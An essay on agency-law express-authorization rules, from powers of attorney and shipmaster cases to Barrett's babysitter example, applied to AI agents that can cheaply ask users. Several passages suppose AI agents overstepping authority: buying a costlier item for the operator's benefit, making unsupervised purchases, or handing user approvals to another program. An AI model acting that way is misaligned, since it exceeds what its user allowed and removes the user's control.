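# Express-authorization rules for AI agents when asking the user is cheap

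## Express grants, implied authority and the choice to ask

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A principal can rarely spell out every step of a task, so courts let an agent infer permission for ordinary steps from the principal's words and the circumstances. This permission is called implied authority. For some serious acts, such as giving away the principal's property or borrowing on the principal's credit, courts and legislatures have often required an express grant, meaning words from the principal that name the kind of act. Such a requirement is called an express-grant rule, or express-authorization rule, and the classic example is the strict reading of powers of attorney. Many of these rules date from times when reaching a principal by letter might take weeks. An AI agent, software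 that carries out tasks for a user, can usually ask that user a question in seconds. How strong the case for express grants remains depends on the reasons for requiring them.

### The babysitter and the credit card

Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the best-known recent example in her concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A parent hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett granted that the trip might fit the instruction literally, but she found it "highly doubtful" that it fit a reasonable understanding of the instruction. Permission to spend money on fun normally covers ice cream or a movie, and a parent who wanted to allow such a big trip would have said so more clearly.

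The Secretary of Education had relied on a 2003 statute to cancel an estimated $430 billion of student debt, according to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Agency 3d*. The Court held that the statute did not authorize the plan. Barrett used the babysitter to defend the "major questions doctrine", under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it has given an agency the power to make a decision of vast economic and political significance. She thought the doctrine was common sense about delegation.

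Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested whether ordinary people share that common sense. They recruited 500 Americans online and analyzed 475 sets of answers. Everyone read that a parent had given a weekend babysitter a card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each person then read one of five endings, judged whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 to 7.

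| What the babysitter did | Judged a violation | Mean reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie for everyone | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and left the credit card alone | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a movie that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 3.32 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

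Of those who read about the amusement park, 92% thought the babysitter had followed the instruction. Nine in ten thought so even of those who read about the alligator. But people did not accept the babysitter spending the parent's money on himself or herself.

Law professor Josh Blackman replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* that he still thought a road trip with a hotel stay needs express authorization, at least for an occasional sitter, and wondered whether parents would have answered differently. Tobia and colleagues reran the study to check. Of the 445 people in the second analysis, 38% had children and 21% had hired a babysitter, and neither group's answers differed from the rest. Ilya Somin, another law professor, had shared Barrett's intuition and conceded in the same blog's *Of Babysitters and Major Questions* that the result counted against it. But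 he noted that someone left alone with children for a whole weekend already has sweeping authority, and probably a good deal of trust. When the sitter is paid $20 to $25 an hour, another $200 or $300 for tickets and a room is a modest addition. That seems right, and it applies well beyond babysitters, because how big an act looks depends on what the principal has already entrusted to the agent.

The survey's wording probably also made respondents more likely to answer "followed". Its parent tells the babysitter to use the card for fun, which is closer to an order to spend than what Barrett's parent does, which is to hand over a card and ask for fun. That would explain why half the respondents saw a violation in a free evening of card games. Every version also ended with the children having fun, so respondents already knew that the babysitter's choice had turned out well.

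The babysitter could have called the parent before leaving town. One phone call would have settled the matter, whatever common sense suggests. Barrett's example doesn't include this option, and none of the survey's questions were about whether the babysitter should have called.

### What an agent may infer

American courts usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's "manifestations" (words and conduct) designate or imply, and to do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act.

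The section then defines "reasonably". If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. If not, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. A similar test applies to the agent's view of the principal's goals.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, gives some simple examples. A driver asked to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, and an auctioneer may accept bids. An agent who buys rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In a similar real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney who signed an arbitration agreement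 in a client's hospital admission papers had no authority to do so.

Under Section 2.02, enough context can authorize a very large act that the principal never mentioned, so the section is not an express-grant rule. Barrett said her answer would change if the parent had left amusement-park tickets on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget for the weekend, or if the babysitter were a grandparent. She contrasted this approach with "clear-statement" rules, under which a court may reject the better reading of a text because the legislature did not speak unequivocally. An express-grant rule in private law works like a clear-statement rule, since it can defeat an act that the principal wanted simply because the principal never named it.

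Tobia and colleagues argue that judges who care about the ordinary meaning of a text should look to the survey's violation column. The other column is more useful to an agency lawyer, because the legal test in § 2.02 depends on reasonable understanding. In that column, the trip scored 4.68, somewhat above the midpoint of 4 and more than two points below pizza and a movie. People apparently thought the trip was permissible but a worse response to the instruction. When an agent notices such a gap, it is a good time to ask.

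### When an agent has to ask

The three subsections of § 2.02 do not mention asking. They set a standard based on the circumstances at hand and do not address whether the agent should have sought more information. Courts and scholars fill some of that gap with a duty to seek clarification, which requires the agent to ask the principal what is wanted or allowed before acting. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Restatement, for the point that an agent can come under this duty "in some circumstances". But Kolt adds in a footnote that seeking clarification may burden the principal and undermine the value of delegating at all.

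That footnote involves at least two burdens of asking. The first is the delay and effort of reaching the principal, which the telegraph, the telephone and the chat window have reduced. The second is the demand on the principal's attention, since people delegate so that they can think about something else, and a question interrupts them however quickly it arrives. DeMott also observes that a principal may leave an instruction vague on purpose, because the agent has better training or because nobody could list every contingency beforehand. An agent who asks about every vague point has misunderstood the job.

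AI systems are agents only by analogy. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software does not agree to serve a principal, and that the law cannot discipline it with penalties as it does a human agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to do so.

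The analogy is close here because a user's instructions to software are as incomplete as a parent's to a babysitter. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million by selling things online. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what it may sell, how it may market the goods, and when it should come back for consent. Riedl and Desai describe a smaller, real case in which a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Normally one would infer that the user wanted eggs at a sensible price. But if bird flu has just emptied the shelves, some users would pay that much and others would go without. The bot cannot tell from the instruction "buy eggs" which kind of user it has, but it can find out by asking.

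Kolt sees promise in training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, because such agents are more likely to seek clarification. This approach addresses agents' willingness to ask, but not how many questions are too many.

### Five reasons for requiring an express grant

People who defend express-grant rules tend to run several justifications together. At least five are worth separating, because cheap asking affects them differently.

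The simplest of the five reasons is that the principal probably did not mean to allow the act. Most people who hire help do not intend the helper to give away their savings, so a court that demands specific words will usually reach the result the principal wanted. Barrett gives this reason when she writes that she expects clarity because of the intuition that the parent is in charge, and that if a judgment is significant "we expect the parent to make it". This reason seems to depend most on how hard it is to ask, because a presumption about what someone meant is a substitute for finding out. The presumption can also be wrong, as the survey suggests it may be for amusement parks, and asking corrects the error in either direction. The presumption still has some use when a dispute reaches court and nobody asked at the time.

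Express grants also guard against agents who exploit loose wording. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that the permitted uses of a delegated power are narrower than its possible uses. In the survey, 89% of respondents condemned the babysitter who rented a private movie, an obvious abuse, but cases are harder when self-interest is difficult to see. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. Making it easy to ask does little to prevent this directly, because an agent that gains from ambiguity has no incentive to resolve it. But it does weaken the agent's later excuse that it misread the instruction, since it could have checked in ten seconds.

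Third parties also need proof of an agent's authority. When a stranger asks to borrow in a customer's name, a bank clerk cannot know what the two agreed in private, but a document that names the power to borrow shows that the stranger has it. How easily the agent can ask the principal seems nearly irrelevant here, at least while only the agent can ask. Even if the agent called the customer and received a clear yes, the clerk would be no better off without a verifiable record of the answer or a way to ask the customer directly. *Yazedjian* shows that a signature accepted from an agent without authority may not bind the principal.

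A fourth justification is that requiring express authorization makes the principal deliberate. Someone who has to write "my agent may make gifts of my property" has to think, at least briefly, about gifts. Barrett described a similar reason for requiring clear words from Congress, which is that it forces legislators to think twice before they delegate. She then denied that this explained the babysitter example, where nobody is trying to make the parent "think hard". It may still be a good reason for private principals, and it could be stronger when asking is easy. Putting a grant into words prompts thought partly because it takes effort, whereas tapping "allow" on a screen takes almost none, and people pay less attention as such requests pile up (approval fatigue). But a question at the moment of action is about a specific gift to a specific person, so it may prompt more careful thought than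 a clause drafted years earlier. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Finally, some acts cannot be undone. A parent can often return a purchase or dispute a hotel bill, but a completed gift is generally gone. When a mistake would be permanent, it makes sense to want more certainty before the agent goes ahead, which can come from specific words or from asking. This reason does depend on how easy it is to ask, because the easier asking becomes, the harder it is to justify not asking before an irreversible act. It doesn't particularly favor words written in advance over an answer given on the spot, but the answer has to be a good one, since a careless yes can also lead to a permanent mistake.

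### Two predictions

These reasons support two opposite expectations about what happens when asking becomes cheap.

On one view, a duty to ask makes express grants unnecessary. Lists of named powers were useful because agents could not reach their principals with questions. If a principal is always reachable, they can give a general instruction, and the agent can act on whatever is reasonably clear and ask about doubtful cases. The principal's approval then authorizes the act as fully as a written clause would have, and the principal can see the actual transaction when giving it. This argument should persuade anyone who thinks express-grant rules are mainly guesses about what principals want.

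The rival prediction is that express grants will be read more strictly. Section 2.02 protects an agent who reasonably misunderstands, and what counts as reasonable depends on the agent's situation. A babysitter who can't reach the parents has to make some decision about Saturday, so a court might forgive a generous reading of "fun", but a babysitter with a phone can ask. On this view, if the agent could have asked, general words no longer cover doubtful acts, and the agent needs permission that names the act. This view appeals more to someone worried about exploitation or irreversible losses.

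Both predictions have the agent asking more often, so a rise in questions would not decide between them. They differ on the agent who has good evidence of permission and does not ask. Suppose the parent did leave amusement-park tickets on the kitchen counter, and the babysitter saw them, took them as permission for the trip and drove off without calling. If a duty to ask has replaced express grants, the tickets are enough, because they left little doubt to clear up. If the ease of asking has made the rule stricter, the babysitter has broken it, because the tickets might have been for next weekend and it would have been easy to call and check.

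## Powers of attorney: acts that must be named

A power of attorney is a signed document in which a principal gives an agent authority to act, often for years and over many kinds of business. It is a standing grant, meaning authority given once, in advance, for a whole class of acts. The agent shows it to banks and buyers, who rely on it. English and American judges were already reading these documents strictly when a question to a principal overseas could take months to answer. But the cases mostly suggest that slow mail did not produce the strict rule, and that the rule still had a purpose after the telegraph.

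### Attwood's bills and Hawtayne's mine

The Court of King's Bench in London decided *Attwood v. Munnings* in 1827. Justice Neil Gorsuch retold the case in his concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs. Munnings had given an agent power to act "generally for him and in his name" and to do whatever was requisite, expedient and advisable in his affairs, as Munnings could in person. The agent then accepted certain debts on Munnings's behalf, and Attwood sued for payment.

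In commerce at the time, a person usually accepted a debt by signing a bill of exchange, a written order to pay a stated sum on a stated date. Whoever held the bill could then demand the money from the person who had accepted it. The court held that Munnings did not have to pay, because judges had to read powers of attorney strictly and this one gave the agent "no express power" to accept debts.

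Gorsuch does not report where Munnings was at the time, or whether the agent could have reached him. The phrase about acting in person suggests a principal who expected to be away, as people who sign such documents often do. But the reasoning Gorsuch quotes does not depend on distance. The judges looked for certain words in the document, and those words would have been missing wherever Munnings was. If anything, distance should have helped Attwood, because an agent's lack of a power may harm the business much more when the principal is far away than when he is close enough to sign for himself.

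Careful principals could deal with this before leaving by naming the power. In July 1826, a year before *Attwood*, Thomas Newbold of New York appointed two agents as he was about to leave for England. Judge Hopkinson recounted in *Ogden v. Gillingham* (1829) that Newbold authorized either of them to draw bills, checks and notes, and to "accept, indorse and pay the same" as they considered necessary in managing the business. Newbold would be hard to consult from England, so he granted these powers before he sailed. If many merchants drafted this way, that would also help explain why a court would treat a missing power as one the principal had withheld.

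An older Virginia case, *Blane v. Proudfit* (1802), fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence. A merchant abroad wrote to a correspondent in Virginia to ask for grain, with instructions to draw bills for the price. According to the reporter's summary, the agent could not exceed those powers, so the merchant's absence did not widen them. But the summary concerns a seller who sold the grain without referring to the agency or the merchant, which was a good reason in itself not to make the merchant pay.

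In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), a mine manager had borrowed money from bankers for the mine's operations, on the credit of its owners. Natelson (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Take on the Major Questions Doctrine*, quotes the court's reasoning: the manager's appointment gave authority to run the mine "in the usual manner", and the bankers had not proved that the manager had express authority to borrow or that borrowing was necessary in the ordinary course of the undertaking. Gorsuch adds that the court applied this reasoning even "in cases of necessity", where the manager borrowed to meet an "emergency suddenly arising".

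The court put the risk on the lender, even though an agent in a sudden emergency has no time to ask, the principal may lose a great deal if the agent does nothing, and most owners would probably prefer a loan to a ruined mine. A rule meant to cope with slow communication would probably have let the agent borrow. Judges made an exception for the master of a damaged ship in a foreign port, who could pledge the ship to pay for repairs, but they did not extend it to mine managers.

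### The reasons that judges gave

Joseph Story, a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, set out the rule in his 1839 treatise on agency. An agent acting under a formal document has the authority that the document gives "in terms", plus whatever is "necessary and proper" to carry out that authority (quoted in Robe 2026, *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*). An 1840 edition of the English writer William Paley's treatise is a little stricter and adds only what is "absolutely necessary".

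This wording rests on a distinction between main powers and incidental ones. (The old books call main powers "principal powers", but "principal" there doesn't mean the person granting the powers.) The document had to state the main powers but could leave incidental ones unstated. An incidental power had to be less important than the power it served, and either necessary or customary for using it. Natelson gives the example of a steward authorized to manage an estate. The steward could grant short leases, because leasing was less important than managing the whole estate and a normal part of it. But the steward could not sell the land, because a sale was at least as important as management and was not part of a steward's usual work.

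Robe finds two reasons for reading the main powers strictly. One is that people take care over formal documents. Courts therefore presume that a power of attorney contains everything the person intended, so a missing power looks like a refusal. This presumption is a guess about what the principal wanted, though a better-informed one than a guess about a parent's casual remark. Robe takes this reason from the comments to the first two Restatements of Agency, from 1933 and 1958, so it may be a later explanation of a rule that judges had long applied.

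The other reason, also found in the early cases, is danger. In *Emerson v. Providence Hat* (1815), a company had expressly authorized an agent to buy and sell goods. Massachusetts's highest court refused to infer that the agent could let sub-agents sign promissory notes (written promises to pay), which would have let them buy on the company's credit. The court wrote that such a power "may be dangerous". It would be hard to confine the notes to deals that benefited the company, and it would be unreasonable to put the company's whole interest in the hands of "a multitude of inferior agents" when it had chosen and trusted one agent. The court also reasoned that notes were not necessary for buying and selling goods.

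By the end of the nineteenth century, courts applied a stricter test to an agent's power to borrow. New York's highest court said in 1887 that an agent had no implied power to make promissory notes unless the power was "practically indispensable" to the agent's duties. Floyd Mechem, the leading American writer on agency, called the power "so perilous" in his 1914 treatise that it had to be express or follow inevitably from the nature of the job. The report of *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant, Limited v. The Quebec Bank*, an 1893 Privy Council appeal from Quebec, includes the heading "Power to Borrow must be express". Robe argues that such cases create a third category, beside main and incidental powers, for powers that an agent could fairly claim to need for the task but that are too dangerous to infer from mere usefulness. He also includes the power to make gifts and the power to confess judgment,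 which means conceding a creditor's claim in court on the principal's behalf.

The main purpose of a power of attorney is to let the agent manage the principal's affairs, so the agent needs a clear power before making gifts of the principal's property to anyone, including the agent. In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), an agent had drawn checks on the principal's bank account to pay the agent's own debts. Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal thought that a letter from the principal to the bank allowed this, but the House of Lords reversed their decision and adopted the view of the one dissenting judge.

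None of these reasons is that the principal was hard to reach. That is not decisive, since Robe was tracing the origins of the major questions doctrine and had no particular reason to collect remarks about slow mail. The dates are better evidence that slow communication was not the main reason for the rule. A working telegraph cable linked Europe and North America from 1866, and businesses were using telephones well before Mechem called borrowing perilous. Yet a Massachusetts appeals court still required explicit grants of "dangerous" authority in 1995. If slow mail had been the main reason, some court would probably have relaxed the rule during those 130 years because communication had improved. But legal rules often outlive their reasons, and a bank whose lawyers have always insisted on express words will probably continue to do so.

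### What slow mail does explain

An agent who cannot ask has to act on a guess or let the opportunity pass. The longer an answer takes, the more the principal loses from each power the agent lacks. So slow communication is mainly a reason to infer more authority, and it explains the exceptions to the express-grant rule better than the rule itself. A merchant who sends an agent to buy grain abroad doesn't want a letter asking permission to hire a cart, and under the doctrine of incidental powers the agent can hire one without asking. The shipmaster's power to pledge the ship is a larger exception for a similar reason.

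One version of the slow-mail argument does support strictness, because a principal who is hard to consult is also hard to inform. An agent in 1827 could sign bills for months before a principal overseas learned of the first one, and by then the total might be ruinous. Limiting the agent's powers in advance makes up for this poor supervision. Fast communication helps here too, but only if someone tells the principal what is happening, which a dishonest agent won't do. And an honest AI agent can make a hundred purchases while its user is at lunch, so the user may be as far behind events as a merchant waiting for a ship, even though a message would arrive at once.

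The strict rule also does less harm when asking is easy. The owners of the mine in *Hawtayne* could have approved the loan if the manager had been able to ask them, and their approval would have been an express grant. A rule that requires express words mostly leads agents to ask when they can reach the principal, but when they can't, it blocks every loan, including those the principal would have wanted. By that reasoning, the rule did the most harm in 1841 and has done less and less since. This is a reason to expect that courts and designers will keep express-grant rules, or tighten them, as asking becomes easier.

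Even when the principal answers quickly, third parties still need proof of the agent's authority. Attwood could have asked to see Munnings's document before taking the debt. English law later built on that idea in the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, under which a signature "by procuration" (usually written "per pro") gives notice that the signer has only limited authority. A careful buyer of the bill therefore asks to see the document.

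### Loose wording and the limits of withdrawal

Gorsuch gives a reason for strict reading that fits *Attwood* well. Common-law judges, he writes, understood that principals sometimes use broad language because few documents can anticipate every eventuality. They also saw that agents could "exploit loose language" to benefit themselves at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. Judges read the documents strictly because they were "pro-principal" rather than hostile to agents as such.

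This puts Gorsuch at odds with Barrett, who treats the demand for clear words as common sense about what a speaker meant. Gorsuch replies that common sense can't explain many of the Court's decisions, in which the losing side often had a strong argument from the ordinary meaning of the words. He thinks the rule is deliberately biased to protect the person who delegates. *Attwood* seems to fit his account better than hers, because on a plain reading, power to do anything Munnings could do in person includes accepting debts.

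The disagreement affects how much a quick question can replace, since asking does little to stop an agent who profits from vague wording. In *Reckitt*, for example, the agent who paid personal debts with the principal's checks could have asked first, and presumably had a fair idea of what the principal would say. Nothing that Gorsuch or Natelson reports suggests that the mine manager in *Hawtayne* gained personally from the loan, so the danger of borrowing better explains that case.

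Gorsuch also points out that a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority when the agent oversteps. To do the same, Congress would have to pass a new statute, probably over the veto of a President who wants to keep the power. But Gorsuch notes that withdrawal solves the private principal's problem only for the future ("prospectively").

Suppose an agent with vaguely worded powers borrows $50,000 in the principal's name on Monday, and the principal finds out on Friday. The principal can then withdraw the agent's authority to prevent a second loan, but this doesn't undo the first. If the vague wording covered borrowing, the bank made a valid contract with the principal and can insist on repayment. The principal might sue the agent, but could recover only what the agent can pay, and perhaps nothing if the court has just decided that the agent was allowed to borrow. Under a strict reading,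 the agent had no power to borrow, so the principal never owed the money (unless the principal had led the bank to believe the agent could borrow), and the bank has to pursue the agent.

Withdrawal also depends on the principal finding out, so it is a decent protection against an agent who oversteps a little each week but a poor one against a single large act. An agent can borrow money, give property away or sell land in one act large enough to make later withdrawal pointless.

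Gorsuch cites eight cases, four English and four American, to show that the major questions doctrine is old. Natelson, who has written on the Constitution's roots in agency law, objects to this history. Six of the cases, including *Attwood* and *Hawtayne*, date from the nineteenth century, decades after ratification, so they are poor evidence of what the Constitution's framers assumed. Natelson thinks the two earlier ones are weak for other reasons. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), a judge held that a minister had no legal power to order the seizure of an author's papers, but the judge was looking for that power in the common law, not interpreting a statute. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), a cutlers' company had seized forks it considered badly made, and the court held that Parliament had not expressly given it that power. But corporations then had no incidental powers, so they are a bad model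 for agents who had them.

This objection has little effect on private law, because an 1841 case is good evidence of what judges required of a mine manager in 1841. Natelson's alternative to Gorsuch's history has more bearing on agents, because he accepts the doctrine and derives it from incidental authority. On his account, a power is "extraordinary" if it fails the test for an incidental power, either because it is as important as the powers the principal expressly gave or because it is neither customary nor necessary for using them. If he is right, private law needs no separate express-grant rule. The limits of implied authority are enough, and they depend on what the principal has already entrusted to the agent, much as Somin said of the weekend babysitter.

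Natelson reads *Hawtayne* in this way and italicizes the court's references to custom and necessity. The emergency complicates his reading, because a loan that saves a mine looks necessary, at least at the time. One could answer that borrowing is too weighty to count as incidental to running a mine, or that only the ordinary needs of the business count. But Robe's separate category of dangerous powers explains the result more directly.

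### The modern list

Many American states now set out the acts that need an express grant in a statute. The usual model is the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model laws for the states, completed in 2006. Under section 201 of the Act, an agent may do the following only if the power of attorney expressly grants the authority:

- create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust during the principal's lifetime;
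- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, under which a co-owner takes the property when the other owner dies;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life-insurance policy;
- delegate the authority that the power of attorney grants;
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor benefit under a retirement plan;
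- exercise fiduciary powers (powers that the principal holds for someone else's benefit) that the principal is free to delegate;
- disclaim property, which means refusing an inheritance or similar transfer. The drafters left this last item optional for each state.

Section 201 also covers wording like Munnings's. If a document authorizes the agent to do everything the principal could do, the agent receives general powers over property, banking, insurance, taxes and similar subjects, but none of the powers on the list.

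Borrowing no longer needs specific words. Under section 208, an agent with general authority over banking may borrow money and sign promissory notes. A general grant would therefore now often cover the acts in dispute in *Attwood* and *Hawtayne*, but not gifts, the subject of *Reckitt*. The official comment to section 201 explains the list of acts that do need specific words by the risk they pose to the principal's property and estate plan. Most of them give something away for nothing or change who will inherit. The agent is often a son or daughter who stands to gain, and many of the results are hard to reverse. A loan brings money in, and managing an old person's finances may well require one. The drafters don't seem to have ranked acts by the sums involved, since a loan can be far larger than a gift.

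Before writing the Act, the drafters also had a survey of lawyers in the field, which drew 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. According to the Act's prefatory note, more than 70 percent of respondents agreed that a power of attorney should expressly state any authority to make gifts. That is solid support for the item on gifts, but weaker support for the rest of the list. The respondents were also lawyers, who see the families in which something went wrong, rather than principals. The people whom Tobia and colleagues surveyed about the babysitter were much more willing to find permission in general words, although they too objected to an agent who spent the principal's money on private enjoyment.

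On the Act's optional form, the principal grants general powers by initialing each subject or a single line that covers them all. The listed acts are in a separate part of the form, under a warning that granting them could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it at death. The principal must initial each of these acts separately. This encourages deliberation and requires only a few extra marks, probably once or twice in a lifetime. But initials beside "make a gift" only show that the principal considered gifts in general. The Act limits this problem by capping the size of gifts unless the document provides otherwise. It also bars an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from using the listed powers for the agent's own benefit without further express permission.

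For many people who sign these forms, the agent cannot fill this gap by asking later. Under the Act, a power of attorney stays in force after the principal loses mental capacity unless the document provides otherwise, and people often sign one for exactly that situation. By the time the agent considers making a gift, the principal may have severe dementia and be unable to answer questions or withdraw the agent's authority. The initials on the form may then be the last reliable record of what the principal wanted to allow.

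The drafters gave agents wide general powers, because somebody has to pay the bills and sell the house when the principal no longer can, and they required specific words only for a short list of acts. So an unreachable principal is not simply a reason for strictness. For the acts on the list, the rule can block something the principal wanted. A grandmother who gave each grandchild money every Christmas, and would gladly have continued, may have left the line about gifts blank because she was in a hurry. Her agent has to stop the gifts, and only a court might be able to help. The user of an AI agent can normally answer questions, so a forgotten line need not be permanent. For the same reason, incapacity is a poor argument for demanding that such a user name every serious act in advance.

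The drafters had good reason to include delegation, even though, unlike the other listed powers, it moves no property. A principal chooses an agent partly for that person's judgment and honesty, and grants every other power on the assumption that this person will use it. If the principal has initialed the line on gifts and the agent could freely pass that authority on, someone the principal has never met could give away the principal's savings. The Massachusetts court had the same worry in 1815 about a hat company's inferior agents. Delegation also limits the agent's liability, since under section 114 of the Act an agent who properly delegates is not liable for the other person's mistakes if the agent chose and monitored that person carefully. An agent may still hire an accountant or a lawyer without special permission, because the agent still makes the decisions.

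Section 201 limits what agents may delegate, and principals may still appoint whomever they like. A user who knowingly turns on software that gives approvals on their behalf is therefore making the kind of choice the Act leaves to principals. But if an AI agent, without the user's permission, passed its task to a second program or let that program answer questions the agent was supposed to ask the user, the user would lose control over who decides.

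## The Julia Blake: a shipmaster who could have telegraphed

The master of a damaged ship in a foreign port could borrow in an emergency, although the court in *Hawtayne v. Bourne* refused to give mine managers the same power. Masters usually borrowed by bottomry, a loan secured on the ship or its cargo. The loan was repayable only if the voyage succeeded, so lenders added a premium called maritime interest. The old cases call this sort of pledge of ship or cargo "hypothecation".

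A master needed this power because a ship without masts could lie in port for months while letters crossed the ocean. But courts kept the power narrow. In *Walden et al* (1816), usually called *The Aurora*, the U.S. Supreme Court made the lender prove that the voyage or the ship's safety required the money, and that the master could not have bought supplies with the owner's funds or credit.

Pledging the cargo was harder to justify, because the cargo owner, unlike the shipowner, had not chosen the master and had only paid to have goods carried. The English admiralty judge Sir William Scott nevertheless held in *The Gratitudine* (1801) that a master could pledge cargo to pay for repairs, because an emergency could make the master the cargo owner's agent. Lawyers now call this doctrine agency of necessity. The Privy Council explained in *The Hamburg* (1864) that the master's authority arose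 because something had to be done and nobody present had authority to decide what. Chief Justice Drake of the U.S. Court of Claims later quoted that passage at length.

In the shipmaster cases, the stated reason for the agent's authority was the principal's absence. The courts that read powers of attorney strictly did not say they did so because principals were hard to reach, so the shipmaster cases better show what happens when asking becomes easy.

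### A cargo of rosewood

The Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York decided *The Julia Blake* in 1879. The case concerned a brigantine that left Rio de Janeiro for New York around March 31, 1876, with 582 rosewood logs. Peter Blake of Nova Scotia owned the ship, and Abraham Knowlton was its master. About 200 logs belonged to James Philip Mee, the merchant who had shipped them from Rio. The rest belonged to Winthrop Cunningham & Sons of Philadelphia, who were to receive the whole cargo. In early May, in fair weather, the rigging parted and the masts fell. The lender later conceded that the rigging had been rotten from the start. On May 27 Knowlton brought the ship into St. Thomas, then a Danish island in the Caribbean.

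St. Thomas had a telegraph line to New York, which worked throughout the ship's stay. Messages could also reach Rio by way of New York, London, Lisbon and Pernambuco. A cable broke in Brazil on July 21, but even after that they took only about five days. Knowlton sent one telegram, on May 29, to tell Blake that the ship was dismasted and leaking. He sent nothing to Cunningham & Sons. Mee had given him a letter that named the Philadelphia firm and told him to use the merchants Lamb & Co. if he had to stop at St. Thomas. Knowlton hired Lamb & Co. but told them he had lost his papers.

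The repairs were finished on July 22, and Knowlton advertised for a loan of about $7,500, secured by the ship, the cargo and the freight (the fee for carrying the cargo). Only the Bank of St. Thomas made an offer, at 14 percent. Knowlton then revealed that the bills came to $11,600, and the bank lent him that amount instead. It checked that the security was large enough and the papers were in order, but did not ask whether the cargo's owners knew.

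Nobody paid the debt when the ship reached New York, so the bank sued. The ship sold for about $4,500, which left about $3,500 after the crew's wages and the costs of the sale. The debt with interest was about $13,200, so if the pledge was valid, roughly $9,700 would have to come from the cargo, which was worth about $18,000. Another ship could have carried the rosewood on from St. Thomas for $1,000 to $1,500, and the wood would have kept in storage for months.

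### Two grounds for one result

Every court that heard the case held the pledge of the cargo void, but the Circuit Court and the Supreme Court gave different reasons.

Judge Blatchford of the Circuit Court adopted the English rule that a master may not pledge cargo without communicating with its owner if that is practicable. The test, taken from *The Hamburg*, was whether the master could reasonably expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. If he could, the emergency that makes him an agent for the cargo never arises. A master who could have asked but didn't therefore lacks the power to pledge the cargo, rather than merely misusing it. Judge Choate, whose district court decision Blatchford approved, wrote that there was no necessity when the telegraph put the owner "so close at hand".

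The cost of a telegram did not excuse Knowlton either. Choate called the price of a message to the United States "trifling". Telegraphing Rio cost about $5.25 in gold per word, so an eleven-word message, the length of the one Knowlton sent to Blake, would have cost about $58. That was a lot of money in 1876, but only half of one percent of the loan. Choate added that Knowlton would have needed to telegraph Rio only if he had carelessly lost the name of the firm in Philadelphia.

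Chief Justice Waite, writing for the Supreme Court in *The Julia Blake* (1883), relied on the lack of any urgent need and expressly declined to decide whether the English rule was also American law. A master acting in an emergency "can only do what the owner, if present, ought to do", and no sensible owner would have risked the rosewood on these repairs when another ship could take it for $1,500 at most. Knowlton's two principals had opposed interests, since Blake escaped any part of the debt that fell on the cargo. Without an emergency to give him authority, Knowlton needed the cargo owners' actual consent, which he did not have.

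The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Julia Blake* seems to rest only on the missing consent, given the question Waite left open. The Court's official syllabus mentions only that ground. However, Waite also wrote that there was "no excuse" for failing to tell the cargo's owners in time, and an editor's note in the report of the Circuit Court's decision says the Supreme Court required communication.

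The difference would matter on other facts. If St. Thomas had been out of reach of both telegraph and mail, Blatchford's rule about communication would not have stopped Knowlton, but the pledge would still have failed on Waite's ground because the cargo didn't need the loan. If the cargo had been fruit, no other ship had been available, and Knowlton had borrowed without asking even though the telegraph was working, Blatchford's rule would have made the pledge void, but Waite's opinion does not settle that case. So the Supreme Court's decision is weaker evidence about the effect of easy communication than the unused telegraph suggests.

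### What counted as asking

Blatchford held that the master's message had to state the need to pledge the cargo as well as the need to spend money. On June 1 Lamb & Co. had written to the shipper in Rio that the ship was dismasted and leaking, and that workers were unloading the cargo so that repairs could begin. The letter went by a roundabout route and arrived around July 13. It did not give the cost of the repairs or mention a loan, so Mee could not learn from it that anyone meant to borrow against his rosewood. He therefore had no proposal to refuse, and a vague approval prompt leaves a user in the same position. The Privy Council had rejected a similar message in *The Oriental* (1851), where the master reported damage and expensive repairs but did not mention bottomry.

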